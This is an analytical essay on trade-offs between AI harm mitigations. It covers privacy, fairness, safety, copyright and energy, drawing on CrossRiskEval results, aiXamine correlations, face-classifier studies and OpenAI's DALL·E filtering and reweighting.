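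The same figures show that a total can leave out who was harmed. Passenger airbags saved 132 more people than they killed, but all 32 of the reported dead were children. Someone who believes in firm duties would say that saving more lives overall doesn't settle what the carmakers owed those children. Similarly, a model could leak fewer records overall while leaking more about one small group.

Wiener attributes excessive countervailing risks partly to how institutions divide up work. An agency responsible for one risk has little reason to study the others. People also pay more attention to some hazards than others, vocal interest groups distort decisions, and studying side effects costs money. All of this could apply to AI. A data-protection authority does not rule on copyright, a copyright court does not measure electricity use, and a company's privacy and infrastructure teams may answer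 to different managers.

Wiener's remedy is to maximize the target risk removed minus the countervailing risk added, while limiting both the resources spent on analysis and the harm from mistakes that analysis would have prevented. Workers who clean up a toxic site may have accidents, but they might have had accidents in their other jobs too, so only the additional risk counts against the clean-up. Similarly, if a safety filter removes 1,000 pictures of women from a dataset, and the developer would have discarded 900 of them anyway because they were too small, the filter is responsible for the loss of only 100.

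NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) warns that dealing with each desirable characteristic of an AI system individually will not make the system trustworthy, because "tradeoffs are usually involved". It gives the example of privacy techniques, which can reduce accuracy when data is sparse and so affect decisions about fairness. This agrees with Feldman's theorem about rare examples. NIST's list of characteristics includes privacy and fairness but not copyright or environmental impact, though the framework mentions the latter two elsewhere.

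The framework is less helpful once someone has found a trade-off. NIST says that analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it. It says the resolution depends on the values at stake and that the decision should be transparent and justifiable. NIST's roadmap for the framework lists guidance on navigating trade-offs as a priority for future work. Until that guidance exists, two companies could follow the framework, get the same test results and make opposite choices.

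Copyright law offers a more specific procedure. American courts deciding whether unlicensed copying is fair use sometimes ask whether it benefits the public, and the Supreme Court said in *Google v. Oracle* that they must consider this. In *Fairer Public Benefit in Copyright Law*, Levendowski Tepski (2025) examined key cases about new technologies and found that courts had recognized five kinds of benefit: expression, knowledge, entertainment, competition and efficiency. Some rulings from the 2000s excused biased and privacy-invasive systems because they were efficient. Levendowski Tepski concludes that "a public benefit that ignores public harms is incomplete", and includes bias and environmental destruction among the harms to count. This complicates the same scholar's earlier argument that copyright law can make AI systems worse and that fair use might be part of the solution, which is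 summarized in Authors Alliance's *Amanda Levendowski on Fair Use for Fairer AI* (2018).

The proposed method, FAIRR, has five steps: formalize the purpose, assess the benefits, identify the harms, reconsider the benefits in light of the harms, and report to the client. Suppose a company wants to train an image generator on photographs from the web so small shops can make their own advertisements. Its lawyer would write down that purpose, then list benefits such as cheaper expression and more competition, and harms such as copied photographs, stereotyped pictures of customers and the electricity used. The lawyer would next ask how much of the benefit depends on causing those harms. If licensed photographs would serve the shops almost as well, the case for copying without permission is much weaker.

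Levendowski Tepski gives this job to lawyers because courts usually see a case only after the harm has happened, and Congress is unlikely to agree on a definition of public benefit. Unlike judges and legislators, lawyers also have a professional duty to understand the technology they advise on. The proposal is weakest at its last step, because a client can read the report and go ahead anyway, and the people harmed may never see the report.

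An earlier law-journal note, *The Five-Factor Framework*, accepts that public benefits are relevant to fair use but criticizes how the Supreme Court brought them into the analysis. It argues that the Court's method will make later rulings less clear, and that judges must still discuss each statutory factor and give it due weight. FAIRR partly avoids this problem because lawyers use it before a product exists. But the more a court's decision depends on an open-ended list of benefits and harms, the harder it is for authors and developers to know in advance what the law allows.

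In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Germany's computing society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) propose that developers must complete standardized life-cycle and systemic risk assessments before releasing a model. Each assessment would include a proportionality test that weighs social benefits against environmental harm and injustice. It would be hard to base this requirement on existing standards, since ISO 14040 states that it is not intended for regulatory purposes. They also want independent verification to replace companies' own reports, which would help with the problem of reports that only the client reads.

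Critics worry that joint weighing gives people who dislike a rule a respectable reason to oppose it. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), Rascoff and Revesz objected that this kind of analysis counts the new risks a rule creates but ignores other risks it happens to reduce. For example, stricter limits on carbon monoxide from cars were meant to clean the air, but they also prevented many deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An analyst who looks only for new risks would not count those prevented deaths. Rascoff and Revesz add that the bias gets worse in practice because US courts and the White House office that reviews regulations give more attention to side effects that count against a rule.

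The incentives in AI are similar. A developer who does not want to pay for licences has good reason to fund research on whether licensed data makes models more biased, but much less reason to fund research on whether it makes them leak less. Even honest research takes time, and the harm continues while it is being done.

Counting side benefits as carefully as side effects, as Rascoff and Revesz recommend, can answer much of this objection. Meng and colleagues already do this by testing for synergies as well as conflicts. Rascoff and Revesz also distinguish side effects that follow directly from a rule from those that depend on a longer chain of events. A filter that deletes pictures of women directly reduces the number of such pictures. The claim that better privacy will lull users into revealing more secrets is about how people behave, so it needs separate evidence.

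Wiener denies that the approach is hostile to regulation, and thinks risk regulation has almost certainly done more good than harm overall. Wiener also accepts that some claimed trade-offs are exaggerated. These points do not address delay, but a regulator could keep a duty in force while a developer gathers evidence for an exception. The developer would then have to comply while waiting, and would gain little from prolonging the argument.

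### Building less

The best-known case for smaller systems is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, which asks how big is too big for a language model. Larger models use more energy to train and need more text than anyone can check. Developers therefore take it from the web, where prejudice is common and some groups write much more than others, so even a very large dataset may not be diverse. Bender and colleagues recommend considering the environmental and financial costs before starting, and spending money on choosing and documenting data instead of using everything available.

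Their argument also extends to privacy and copyright. A developer with a small dataset has a better chance of asking permission to use its contents and of finding the personal details in it. Duddu and colleagues also reported that larger models memorize more. If scale contributes to all four harms, smaller systems could lessen several of them at once, leaving fewer conflicts to weigh.

Greater efficiency has not kept energy use or emissions down so far. Schön and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They also note that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite efficiency improvements and more renewable energy. That figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI.

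Utz looks at how people use a model and how its interface encourages them to use it more. The image generator Midjourney makes four pictures for each request by default, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Image 2 can make up to eight. In an earlier survey, heavy users of image generators reported making 2,000 to 5,000 pictures a week. Utz argues that such defaults reflect a taste for abundance rather than technical need. Utz wants people to decide deliberately whether to use AI, but explicitly does not ask them to use it less.

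Utz proposes five design principles:

- **Restraint:** the system presents not using AI as a real option, for instance by suggesting a calculator for arithmetic.
- **Sufficiency:** the output is no larger than the task requires.
- **Selectivity over retention:** the system deletes outputs after a set time unless the user chooses to keep them.
- **Material visibility:** the user sees an estimate of the energy or water that a request consumes.
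- **Friction:** the system pauses or asks for confirmation before an expensive operation.

Some of these measures could affect other harms. Utz supports deletion mainly because it reduces storage, but it would also leave fewer private conversations to steal. The savings from sufficiency depend on how users respond. Generating one picture instead of four cuts the work per request by three quarters, but it saves nothing if the user then makes four requests.

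Utz suggests measuring restraint by collecting requests that a conventional tool could handle equally well and counting how often a system declines, redirects the user or recommends not using AI. But Utz warns that restraint could most hurt people who have no alternative. Someone who can't afford a translator gains little from a suggestion to hire one. A measure adopted for environmental reasons could thus worsen unequal treatment, so this approach needs some joint testing as well.

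A more basic objection is that smaller models may serve some people worse. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model, for example, did much worse than the larger one on the BBQ test of social bias. If a model has to memorize rare examples to handle them correctly, a model with less room for them will probably make more mistakes about small languages and unusual names. Small models can also use a lot of electricity in total. Training a hundred specialized models at 0.05 gigawatt-hours each would take as much as the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus.

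Supporters of smaller systems can reply that a purpose-built model does not have to know everything. A hospital's translation model needs only the languages its patients speak, and its developer can use the money saved on computing to collect good examples of them, with consent. This argument is plausible for a narrow task with a known group of users, but less convincing for a general chatbot, whose users may ask about anything in any language. Here NIST's *Manage* offers supporters of smaller systems some common ground with advocates of joint weighing. It says that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem and recommends weighing a system's risks against its benefits before going ahead.

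Companies could also adopt the vocabulary without changing much, or make users feel guilty while their own data centres keep growing. Utz replies that the principles bind system designers, not users, and that named measurements make empty claims easier to detect. Utz accepts that total use could still grow if savings lead to more consumption, known as a rebound effect, and that design would therefore need support from government policy.

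### The facts in dispute

No experiment can show whether it is wrong to trade one person's privacy for another's equal treatment. But much of the disagreement is about facts, so people on all sides might change their minds if they knew more.

They differ first on how common conflicts are. If one fix in fifty makes another harm worse, a legislator can impose separate duties and handle the exceptions as they come up. If one fix in three does, regulators who work alone will often undo each other's work, and a developer who meets one duty will regularly break another.

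The choice also depends on whether better methods can remove the conflicts. Advocates of firm duties tend to assume that a strict rule will push developers to invent the equivalent of the smart airbag, and sometimes it will. But where Feldman's limit applies, no method can avoid it, and a stricter rule will leave people who are rare in the data worse off until someone collects more examples.

Much of the argument over copyright depends on whether training only on lawful data makes a model worse. If openly licensed text produces a model that is just as good for everyone, requiring authors' consent does society little harm. But if that text leaves out living writers, minority dialects or recent events, requiring consent could make the model less fair. Paying for licences might fill those gaps, though perhaps only for companies that can afford it.

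The case for smaller systems depends on efficiency causing little harm elsewhere. A compressed model may keep its average accuracy while becoming less accurate for a small group, and a developer who checks only the average would report the efficiency gain and miss the harm. Smaller systems are an attractive first step for almost everyone if such losses are small or easy to repair, but if the losses are large, choosing a smaller system means trading one harm for another.

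Joint weighing depends on good tests, and the number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of mitigations. Ten mitigations that a developer can switch on or off produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Testing only the original model, each mitigation alone and each pair would take 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 versions, but would miss any problem that appears only when three or more are combined. If each version needed its own training run, and each run used the 5 gigawatt-hours estimated for the larger Apertus, those 56 versions would use 280 gigawatt-hours. Developers would have to run most of the tests on small models, or on mitigations that do not require retraining, and then check whether the results hold for the model they intend to release.

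## How often a fix for one harm raises another

Whether separate rules can work depends partly on how often fixes interfere with each other, which a few research teams have tried to count. Meng and colleagues compared 32 altered language models with their originals. A fix for one risk significantly worsened another in 83 of 166 comparisons and significantly reduced another in 45. At that rate, legislators could not treat conflicts as rare exceptions. But the count treats a 2% change the same as a 200% change, and it depends on which models and tests the team chose.

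### Nine scores for each model

Meng and colleagues call their method CrossRiskEval. It represents a model M by a risk vector, which is a list of nine scores:

R(M) = (r₁, r₂, …, r₉)

A higher score is always worse.

| Category | Measure | The score rises when the model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | writes more abusive text |
| Safety | Misuse | complies with more requests for help with illegal acts |
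| Safety | Exaggerated safety | refuses more harmless requests |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | makes more mistakes in telling stereotypes from their opposites |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | agrees with more stereotyped statements |
| Fairness | Bias query | answers more questions that assume a stereotype |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | judges privacy less as people do |
| Privacy | Privacy query | answers more direct requests for personal information |
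| Privacy | Privacy leakage | completes more real e-mail addresses |

A fix turns M into a new model with nine scores of its own. The team sets aside the three scores in the category that the fix was meant to improve, and compares the other six with those of the original model. For example, a fairness fix called Unbias raised the privacy agreement score of Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights, from 0.3211 to 0.4358. The relative change is

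(0.4358 − 0.3211) / 0.3211 × 100% = +35.7%.

The 36% increase is in the privacy score, not in the amount of data the model leaked. The score is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the model's judgements about privacy and people's. The scores imply that ρ fell from about 0.36 to about 0.13, so the model's judgements matched people's only loosely before the fix and hardly at all afterwards.

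In each of the five runs, the original and the altered model answer the same prompts with the same random seed, a number that determines the random choices made while generating text. The runs therefore form five pairs, and the t-test computes

t = d / (s / √5),

where d is the average of the five differences and s is their standard deviation. With five pairs, a change is significant at the 5% level if t is above 2.78 or below −2.78.

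Pairing makes the test more sensitive when scores vary a lot between runs. A safety fix called Safe Unlearning raised the small Llama model's leakage score from 0.1996 to 0.2255. This rise of 0.026 was smaller than the standard deviation between runs (about 0.04 to 0.05 for each model), but it was still significant because the two models' scores tended to rise and fall together.

### Conflicts and synergies

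Meng and colleagues built 18 of the models themselves by applying six published fixes, two each for safety, fairness and privacy, to three models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Of the 97 comparisons they kept, 42 were conflicts, 37 were synergies and 18 were inconclusive. The other 14 models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, came from researchers who had developed a fix and released the resulting model. Among these models, 41 of 69 comparisons were conflicts and 8 were synergies.

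Of the 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed a significant change in one direction or the other. If the fixes had no side effects, only about 8 would show one by chance. But a significant change can be tiny, and both small and large changes count as conflicts. On the 8-billion-weight Llama model, a privacy fix called RMU raised agreement with stereotypes from 0.4150 to 0.4244. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, Safe Unlearning raised the share of direct requests for personal information that the model answered from about 2% to 31%.

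Conflicts were much more common in the released models, but the comparison can't show why, because these models differ from one another in method, original model and training data. The test is also less informative for them because several gave the same score to three decimal places in all five runs. That leaves almost no random variation to compare a change with, so nearly any difference is statistically significant.

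The results for the 18 purpose-built models also depend on which harm the fix was meant to reduce:

| Fix aimed at | Effect on | Conflicts | Synergies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Privacy | 14 | 2 |
| Fairness | Safety | 8 | 6 |
| Safety | Privacy | 7 | 9 |
| Safety | Fairness | 2 | 8 |
| Privacy | Fairness | 5 | 6 |
| Privacy | Safety | 6 | 6 |

Fairness fixes worsened privacy in 14 of 17 comparisons, whereas privacy fixes worsened fairness in 5 of 15 and improved it in 6. A regulator who requires fairness fixes therefore has more reason to retest privacy than one who requires privacy fixes has to retest fairness. The 17 comparisons come from only six models and two fairness methods, so they are weaker evidence than 17 independent trials would be. However, none of the four released models with a fairness fix improved significantly on any safety or privacy measure, which is consistent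 with this pattern.

The same fix can also have opposite effects on different models. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Used as a safety fix, it worsened the smallest model's privacy judgements by 28.3% but improved those of the other two by 8.9% and 3.3%. A privacy fix called NPO reduced the smallest model's agreement with stereotypes by 23.0% but increased that of the other two by 4.8% and 13.1%. A developer therefore can't rely on a test of a different model.

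Two fixes for the same harm can also have opposite effects on another harm. The team used two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, to protect privacy. On the smallest model, NPO increased compliance with requests for help with illegal acts by 35.2%, while RMU reduced it by 8.4%. The team did not match the methods for how much they improved privacy, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that many conflicts come from the choice of method rather than a shared cause.

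### The fix or the extra training

Most of these fixes involve further training, which can itself change a model. For four of the conflicts, Meng and colleagues therefore trained the original models on school maths problems instead, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps. In two cases, the maths training reduced the risk that the fix had increased. In the other two, it increased the risk by less than the fix had (10.1% compared with 35.7% for Unbias on the smallest model, and 19.9% compared with 56.3% for another fairness fix on Gemma), so the further training alone could account for roughly a third of the increase.

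However, maths problems may be an unusually harmless baseline. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on several ordinary datasets, using 3,000 examples from each, and used 493 scenarios to test whether the models could tell when sharing someone's information was appropriate. Training on the same collection of maths problems barely changed the scores, but training on sympathetic conversations lowered them by 20 to 24%, and on customer-support exchanges by 17 to 19%. Scores on a standard safety test changed by at most 2%, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the loss of privacy.

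In another experiment, Goel and colleagues paired 3,000 office requests with two equally useful sets of replies. In one set, the assistant asked permission before using e-mails and files from elsewhere, while in the other it used whatever seemed relevant. Neither set contained an explicit privacy violation. Models trained on the cautious replies lost less than 1.5% of their score, while those trained on the other set lost 70% on average.

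The maths controls therefore rule out one kind of harmless training, but not the kind most likely to affect privacy. In two of the four cases, a fairness fix changed privacy judgements. A better control for those cases would be harmless text about people, in the same style as the fairness examples. If that text did as much damage as the fix, developers might be able to avoid the conflict by rewriting the examples.

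### What the tests can miss

Direct questions can make an altered model look safer than it is. A released version of Mistral 7B with a safety fix refused every direct request for personal information, just as the original did. But the success rate of the stronger test, which tries to extract memorized e-mail addresses, rose from 33.8% to 54.1%. The smallest Llama model with the same type of fix answered 31.4% fewer direct requests but leaked 13.0% more in the stronger test.

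Fairness tests can give conflicting results in the same way. The altered Mistral model still refused every question that assumed a stereotype, but its rate of agreement with stereotyped statements rose from 19.1% to 48.8%. Safety training can teach a model to refuse certain kinds of question without changing how it responds when the same subject comes up in another form.

Even a large change in a score may come from something other than the harm it is supposed to measure. An earlier study, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024), illustrates this problem. It tested four models of up to 7 billion weights before and after training them to give answers that people prefer. On average, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150% and leakage of private information by 12%, while accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by 25%. The models also became 31% less likely to miss that an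 action was morally wrong, and toxicity hardly changed.

The bias test measured whether the models agreed with 1,152 prejudiced statements, and Li and colleagues suggest that the training made the models more inclined to agree with whatever a user said. That tendency could also explain the models' better ethics scores. In the ethics test, the models had to say whether each action was wrong, and every action was, so "yes" was always the correct answer. A model that said "yes" more often would appear both more prejudiced and more ethical. This would be a problem for users who ask leading questions, but it would not mean that the model had become more likely to stereotype people unprompted.

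CrossRiskEval has a similar weakness because its bias agreement score also counts how often a model agrees with a statement. Its other measures of bias help, but programs do most of the scoring. For instance, a program that detects refusals determines four of the nine scores.

### Preventing the conflict during training

Meng and colleagues also tried to remove some of the conflicts. In their method, Conflict-Aware Freezing, they first looked for neurons that affect both the risk a fix is meant to reduce and the risk it has increased. For each risk, they chose a word that signals bad behaviour, such as "Sure" in reply to a harmful request, and ranked neurons by how much they contributed to the probability of that word. They kept the neurons near the top of both rankings, then raised and lowered each neuron's activity separately. A neuron was "conflict-entangled" if more activity reduced one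 risk and increased the other.

They found between 30 and 185 such neurons in each of the seven cases they examined. In the five cases where a fix had worsened another risk, resetting these neurons to their original activity reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the rise in the probability of the signal word. Resetting the same number of similar but unrelated neurons made almost no difference. So these neurons probably contribute to the conflicts, though they often explain only part of the change.

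The repair reapplies the fix from the start but holds the weights attached to these neurons at their original values. All other weights train as before until the model meets the same target for the harm the fix is meant to reduce.

| Model and fix | Risk that rose | Original model | Ordinary fix | Fix with freezing | Increase offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.3211 | 0.4358 | 0.3957 | 35.0% |
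| Llama 1B, NPO | Misuse | 0.3712 | 0.5020 | 0.4191 | 63.4% |
| Llama 8B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.2970 | 0.3551 | 0.3095 | 78.5% |
| Gemma 2B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.3185 | 0.3771 | 0.2621 | 196.4% |
| Llama 8B, NPO | Bias recognition | 0.5900 | 0.5990 | 0.5900 | 100.0% |

An offset above 100% means the second risk ended up lower than in the original model. Scores on the general knowledge test were also slightly higher with freezing than with the ordinary fix. In these five cases, the ordinary fix was not on the Pareto frontier for the two risks, because another version met the same target and left the second risk lower.

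To use this repair, a developer must know which other risk has increased. The results cover only that risk, so freezing neurons may have shifted the problem to another one. The team also didn't report a comparison in which it froze randomly chosen neurons, so it's hard to tell how much of the benefit came from choosing the right neurons and how much from training fewer weights.

The method also doesn't show that fairness and privacy share a concept inside the model. The signal word for the privacy agreement test was "Yes", and a neuron that makes a model more likely to output "Yes" could affect any test that asks for agreement. This fits the earlier evidence that a neuron can contribute to several tasks while having one clear meaning.

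### Face images

Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), in *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, ran a similar experiment on image classifiers. They trained models on four datasets to label faces by gender, and applied methods that were each meant to improve one of four properties: fairness, privacy, robustness (how well a model handles altered images) and explainability (how well people can identify the reasons for a decision).

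Differential privacy improved privacy but reduced fairness, explainability and accuracy. Accuracy fell by up to 33 percentage points in some configurations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. A method for improving explainability also made the models more robust but reduced fairness, privacy and accuracy.

The fairness methods made only the most biased models fairer. In all other cases, they reduced fairness, explainability and robustness. A developer who applies a fairness fix as a precaution, without first measuring the bias, could therefore make a reasonably balanced model less fair.

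Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, had the fewest side effects. It improved robustness, explainability and accuracy, and reduced privacy and fairness only slightly. No method improved all four properties, but the side effects varied so much between methods that the choice of method clearly mattered here too. The classifiers only choose between labels, so these results are weak evidence of how often an image generator will reproduce a photograph or draw a stereotype.

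### Why comparisons across models look different

A much larger study seems to contradict the claim that fixes often affect privacy. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored 121 language models on 46 tests, grouped into nine areas, and calculated how strongly the scores in each pair of areas were correlated. Privacy's correlations with the other eight areas averaged only 0.13, ignoring their signs, and six of the eight were not statistically significant.

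The exception was safety alignment, which measures how well a model avoids harmful content. Its correlation with privacy was 0.38, so models that did better on one tended to do better on the other. Differences in safety alignment account for about 14% of the variation in privacy scores (0.38 squared). That share is modest, but it makes "largely unrelated" more accurate than "independent".

The two kinds of study answer different questions. Meng and colleagues examine what happens to a model when someone applies a fix. Deniz and colleagues examine whether models that score well in one area also tend to score well in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each apply a fairness fix, and that higher scores are better:

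| Developer | Fairness, before and after | Privacy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 → 60 | 60 → 55 |
| B | 60 → 70 | 80 → 75 |
| C | 70 → 80 | 60 → 55 |

Each fix lowers privacy by five points, so a before-and-after study would find a conflict in all three cases. But the correlation between fairness and privacy across the three finished models is zero, because the developers started from different levels of privacy. A company choosing between finished models can use the correlation to see that a fair model isn't necessarily private, but a developer deciding whether to apply the fix needs the before-and-after result.

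A developer with more money and better data may do well in every area, so scores can be positively correlated across areas even if each fix worsens another harm. Models from the same family also tend to have similar scores, so the 121 models provide less evidence than 121 independent models would.

The mixed results from CrossRiskEval also make weak correlations less surprising. If a safety fix improves privacy in one model and worsens it in another, the effects will partly cancel out across a large collection of models. Averaging could hide more, because Deniz and colleagues combine four privacy tests into one score, including one of memorized e-mail addresses and one of whether the model refuses direct requests. A model that improves on one and gets worse on the other might appear unchanged.

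Their comparison of successive versions is closer to a before-and-after study. Privacy scores fell by more than two points in five of seven model families, including a drop from 91.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 69.4 for GPT-5, while the overall score rose by almost four points. But xAI's Grok improved on both. As with the two versions of Apertus, no one can tell from the scores which fix, if any, caused the changes. The study does include large commercial models, whereas no model in CrossRiskEval has more than 13 billion weights.

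### Did improving one dimension "consistently" degrade others?

The evidence that fixing one harm worsens others is more mixed than Stanford HAI suggests in its chapter on responsible AI, which lists among its main findings that training techniques aimed at one dimension "consistently degraded others". Of the 18 models that Meng and colleagues built, 16 got significantly worse on at least one measure outside the category the fix was aimed at, but all 18 also got significantly better on at least one. Across all 32 models, 29 had at least one conflict and 22 had at least one synergy.

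The three studies behind the statement do not fully support it either. In the study of face images, data augmentation improved two other properties and slightly reduced the remaining two. The second study, by Cecchini and colleagues, scored 11 finished language models on robustness, accuracy and toxicity and found that no model scored best on all three. It did not apply any training technique, so it cannot show that a technique made anything worse. The third, on institutions that train a shared model without pooling their data, did find that a privacy method reduced accuracy, most of all for hospitals with little data.

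The detailed discussion in the same report is more careful than the headline. It says the direction and size of a trade-off depend on the method, data and setting, and that the studies concern specific tasks rather than general-purpose systems. This fits the reversals in CrossRiskEval better than the headline does. The headline is accurate only in the weaker sense that a fix will usually make at least one other thing worse.

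"Others" also covers less than it might seem to, because CrossRiskEval, the face-image experiment and aiXamine all leave out copyright and energy. A fix could pass all their tests and still double the energy needed for each answer, or make a model more likely to reproduce a novel.

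## Whether content filters and diversity fixes create new bias and errors

Content filters and diversity instructions are common in commercial generators, and developers have documented some of their side effects in detail. In one of the clearest cases, DALL·E 2's filter for sexual and violent pictures reduced the number of women in generated images. OpenAI published its measurements and its correction in 2022.

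### The DALL·E 2 filter

OpenAI first defined the kinds of image it wanted to exclude, collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples of each, and trained classifiers on them. To reduce false alarms, OpenAI then had people label images that the current classifier had flagged, most of which were harmless. To find images that the classifier missed, it trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which violent or sexual images they tended to overlook, and searched the unlabelled data for similar ones.

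A classifier of this kind gives each image a score, and the developer deletes images that score above a chosen cut-off. A low cut-off catches nearly all the harmful images but also deletes many harmless ones. OpenAI chose a low cut-off because it could add missing material later. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the deleted images did not break the company's content policy.

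To measure the effects of filtering, the team trained two versions of GLIDE, another of its image generators, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered one. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model already produced more images of men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. Because only the filtering differed, this is good evidence that reducing explicit material made the gender bias worse.

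The team then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests this may be because the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and because the classifiers themselves were biased.

If the two words had been equally common before filtering, these cuts would have lowered the share of "woman" from 50% to 47.8% (0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94)). That change seems too small to explain why female chief executives almost disappeared. The filter may have removed more women in some settings than in others, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance. A developer who checks only the overall counts could miss a large change for a particular prompt.

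### Giving more weight to the remaining images

OpenAI explains its correction with an example about cats and dogs. If a dataset has 100 photographs of each, and a filter deletes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, 25 dogs and 50 cats remain. A model trained on these would probably draw too many cats. Counting each dog photograph twice in training restores the equal balance.

Real datasets have too many overlapping categories for anyone to set such weights by hand. The team therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. Let u be the share of the unfiltered dataset made up of images of a certain kind, and f their share of the filtered one. The correct guesses are then

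P(unfiltered | image) = u / (u + f) and P(filtered | image) = f / (u + f).

Dividing the first by the second gives the weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image) = u / f.

Multiplying f by u / f restores the original share, u. In the example, u is 1/2 for both dogs and cats. For dogs, f is 1/3, so the weight is 1.5. For cats, f is 2/3, so the weight is 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat. If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

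The method works only if this second classifier is fairly weak. If it could reproduce the filter exactly, it would calculate that removing 5% of the data had made every surviving image more common by the same factor. It would then give them all a weight of 0.95, which would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier built on a small version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It could recognize broad categories that the filter had thinned out, but it couldn't predict exactly which images the filter would delete.

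After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had revealed the bias. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" each differed by 1% from the unfiltered data, one lower and the other higher. (OpenAI's post lists the two words in an inconsistent order, so it is unclear which is which.) The distortion also shrank for most of the other words the team checked.

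The weights correct only the imbalance that the filter introduced. The unfiltered model also drew too few female chief executives, and the weights reproduce that imbalance. They also cannot restore the deleted variety, since counting 25 dog images twice adds no new images. The weights could affect privacy and copyright too, because a weight of 4 has much the same effect as repeating an image four times, and the images that early versions of DALL·E 2 copied before deduplication were repeated ones. OpenAI did not report whether the model copied heavily weighted images more often than others.

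### Narrower filters in DALL·E 3

For DALL·E 3, released in October 2023, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. This kept more of the training data and was meant to reduce the bias against women. OpenAI published no before-and-after figures. In early trials, the people in DALL·E 3's images were mostly white, young and female. A shortage of women was therefore no longer the main problem, but too much else had changed to attribute this to the new filters.

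The early version also sometimes drew suggestive pictures, most noticeably of women, in response to harmless prompts such as one about a picnic in a park. OpenAI doesn't say that the looser filters caused this. It addressed the problem after training by using a classifier to check each finished picture. If the classifier flags a picture, the system draws it again while steering away from sexual content. On a set of prompts designed to provoke such pictures, the rate fell to 0.7%. Each redraw uses more computing, so relaxing a filter before training could shift some of the computing to everyday use.

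That classifier supports the view that crude methods cause many conflicts, because refining it reduced both missed sexual images and false alarms. The first version caught 73.5% of the sexual images in a set from early users and wrongly flagged 22.3% of the harmless images in another test. The team then corrected mislabelled training examples, added pictures in which only a small area was offensive, and checked three sections of each picture instead of only the centre. The final version caught 93.9% of the sexual images and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless ones.

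### A quality filter that favours men and stock photographs

A filter can change who appears in a dataset even if it has nothing to do with offensive content. Many image datasets go through CLIP-filtering, which keeps a picture only if its caption seems to match it. CLIP turns the picture and the caption into two lists of numbers, and a program checks whether the lists are similar enough. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited this step on DataComp, a public benchmark for building image datasets. They followed DataComp's procedure and kept the 30% of 12.8 million pairs with the highest similarity scores.

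Hong and colleagues then used software to guess the gender and age of the people in about 11,000 pictures that showed a single face. There were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. With a second method of guessing gender, the male surplus was smaller but still rose, from about 26% to 39%. They call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter widens the gap by removing a larger share of the pictures of an already scarce group than of a common one.

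The filter also passed captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people much less often than captions with other identity terms. Websites from non-Western countries tended to have low pass rates too. English captions passed 48% of the time, which would have raised their share of the dataset from 35.5% to about 57%. This is unsurprising because CLIP learned from English captions, but it makes the filter a poor choice for a dataset meant to serve speakers of many languages.

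Exclusion amplification did not occur for every group. Faces that the software classed as White made up two thirds of the sample but passed the filter less often than those classed as Black or Latino. Faces classed as Asian passed least often. Among people under 20, girls were more common than boys and also passed more often. Such software guesses are unreliable for some groups, and a low pass rate doesn't prove that CLIP reacted to a person's identity, because some websites have better captions. Hong and colleagues did not train an image generator on the filtered data, so their results show a skew in the data but not how much of it would appear in generated pictures.

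The same filter admitted several kinds of copyrighted material at high rates. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next category. Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to one another, was also among the sites with the highest pass rates. Many pictures from large American and British news sites, including *The New York Times*, also passed, although the broader category of news and media passed less often than average. Pictures for sale probably pass often because sellers describe them carefully so that customers can find them. A developer who selects for accurate captions may therefore also select pictures that require a licence.

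CLIP-filtering also did not replace a content filter. DataComp's developers had already tried to remove sexual material, but 4,104 of the roughly 400,000 pairs whose websites the team could classify (about 1%) came from sites with pornographic, violent or extremist content. CLIP-filtering kept 1,038 of these pairs.

### Word lists and minority dialects

For text, developers have often used a cruder method, deleting any page that contains a word from a list. C4, a large English dataset made from a 2019 copy of the web, was filtered with a list first compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the dataset with a version made without this step.

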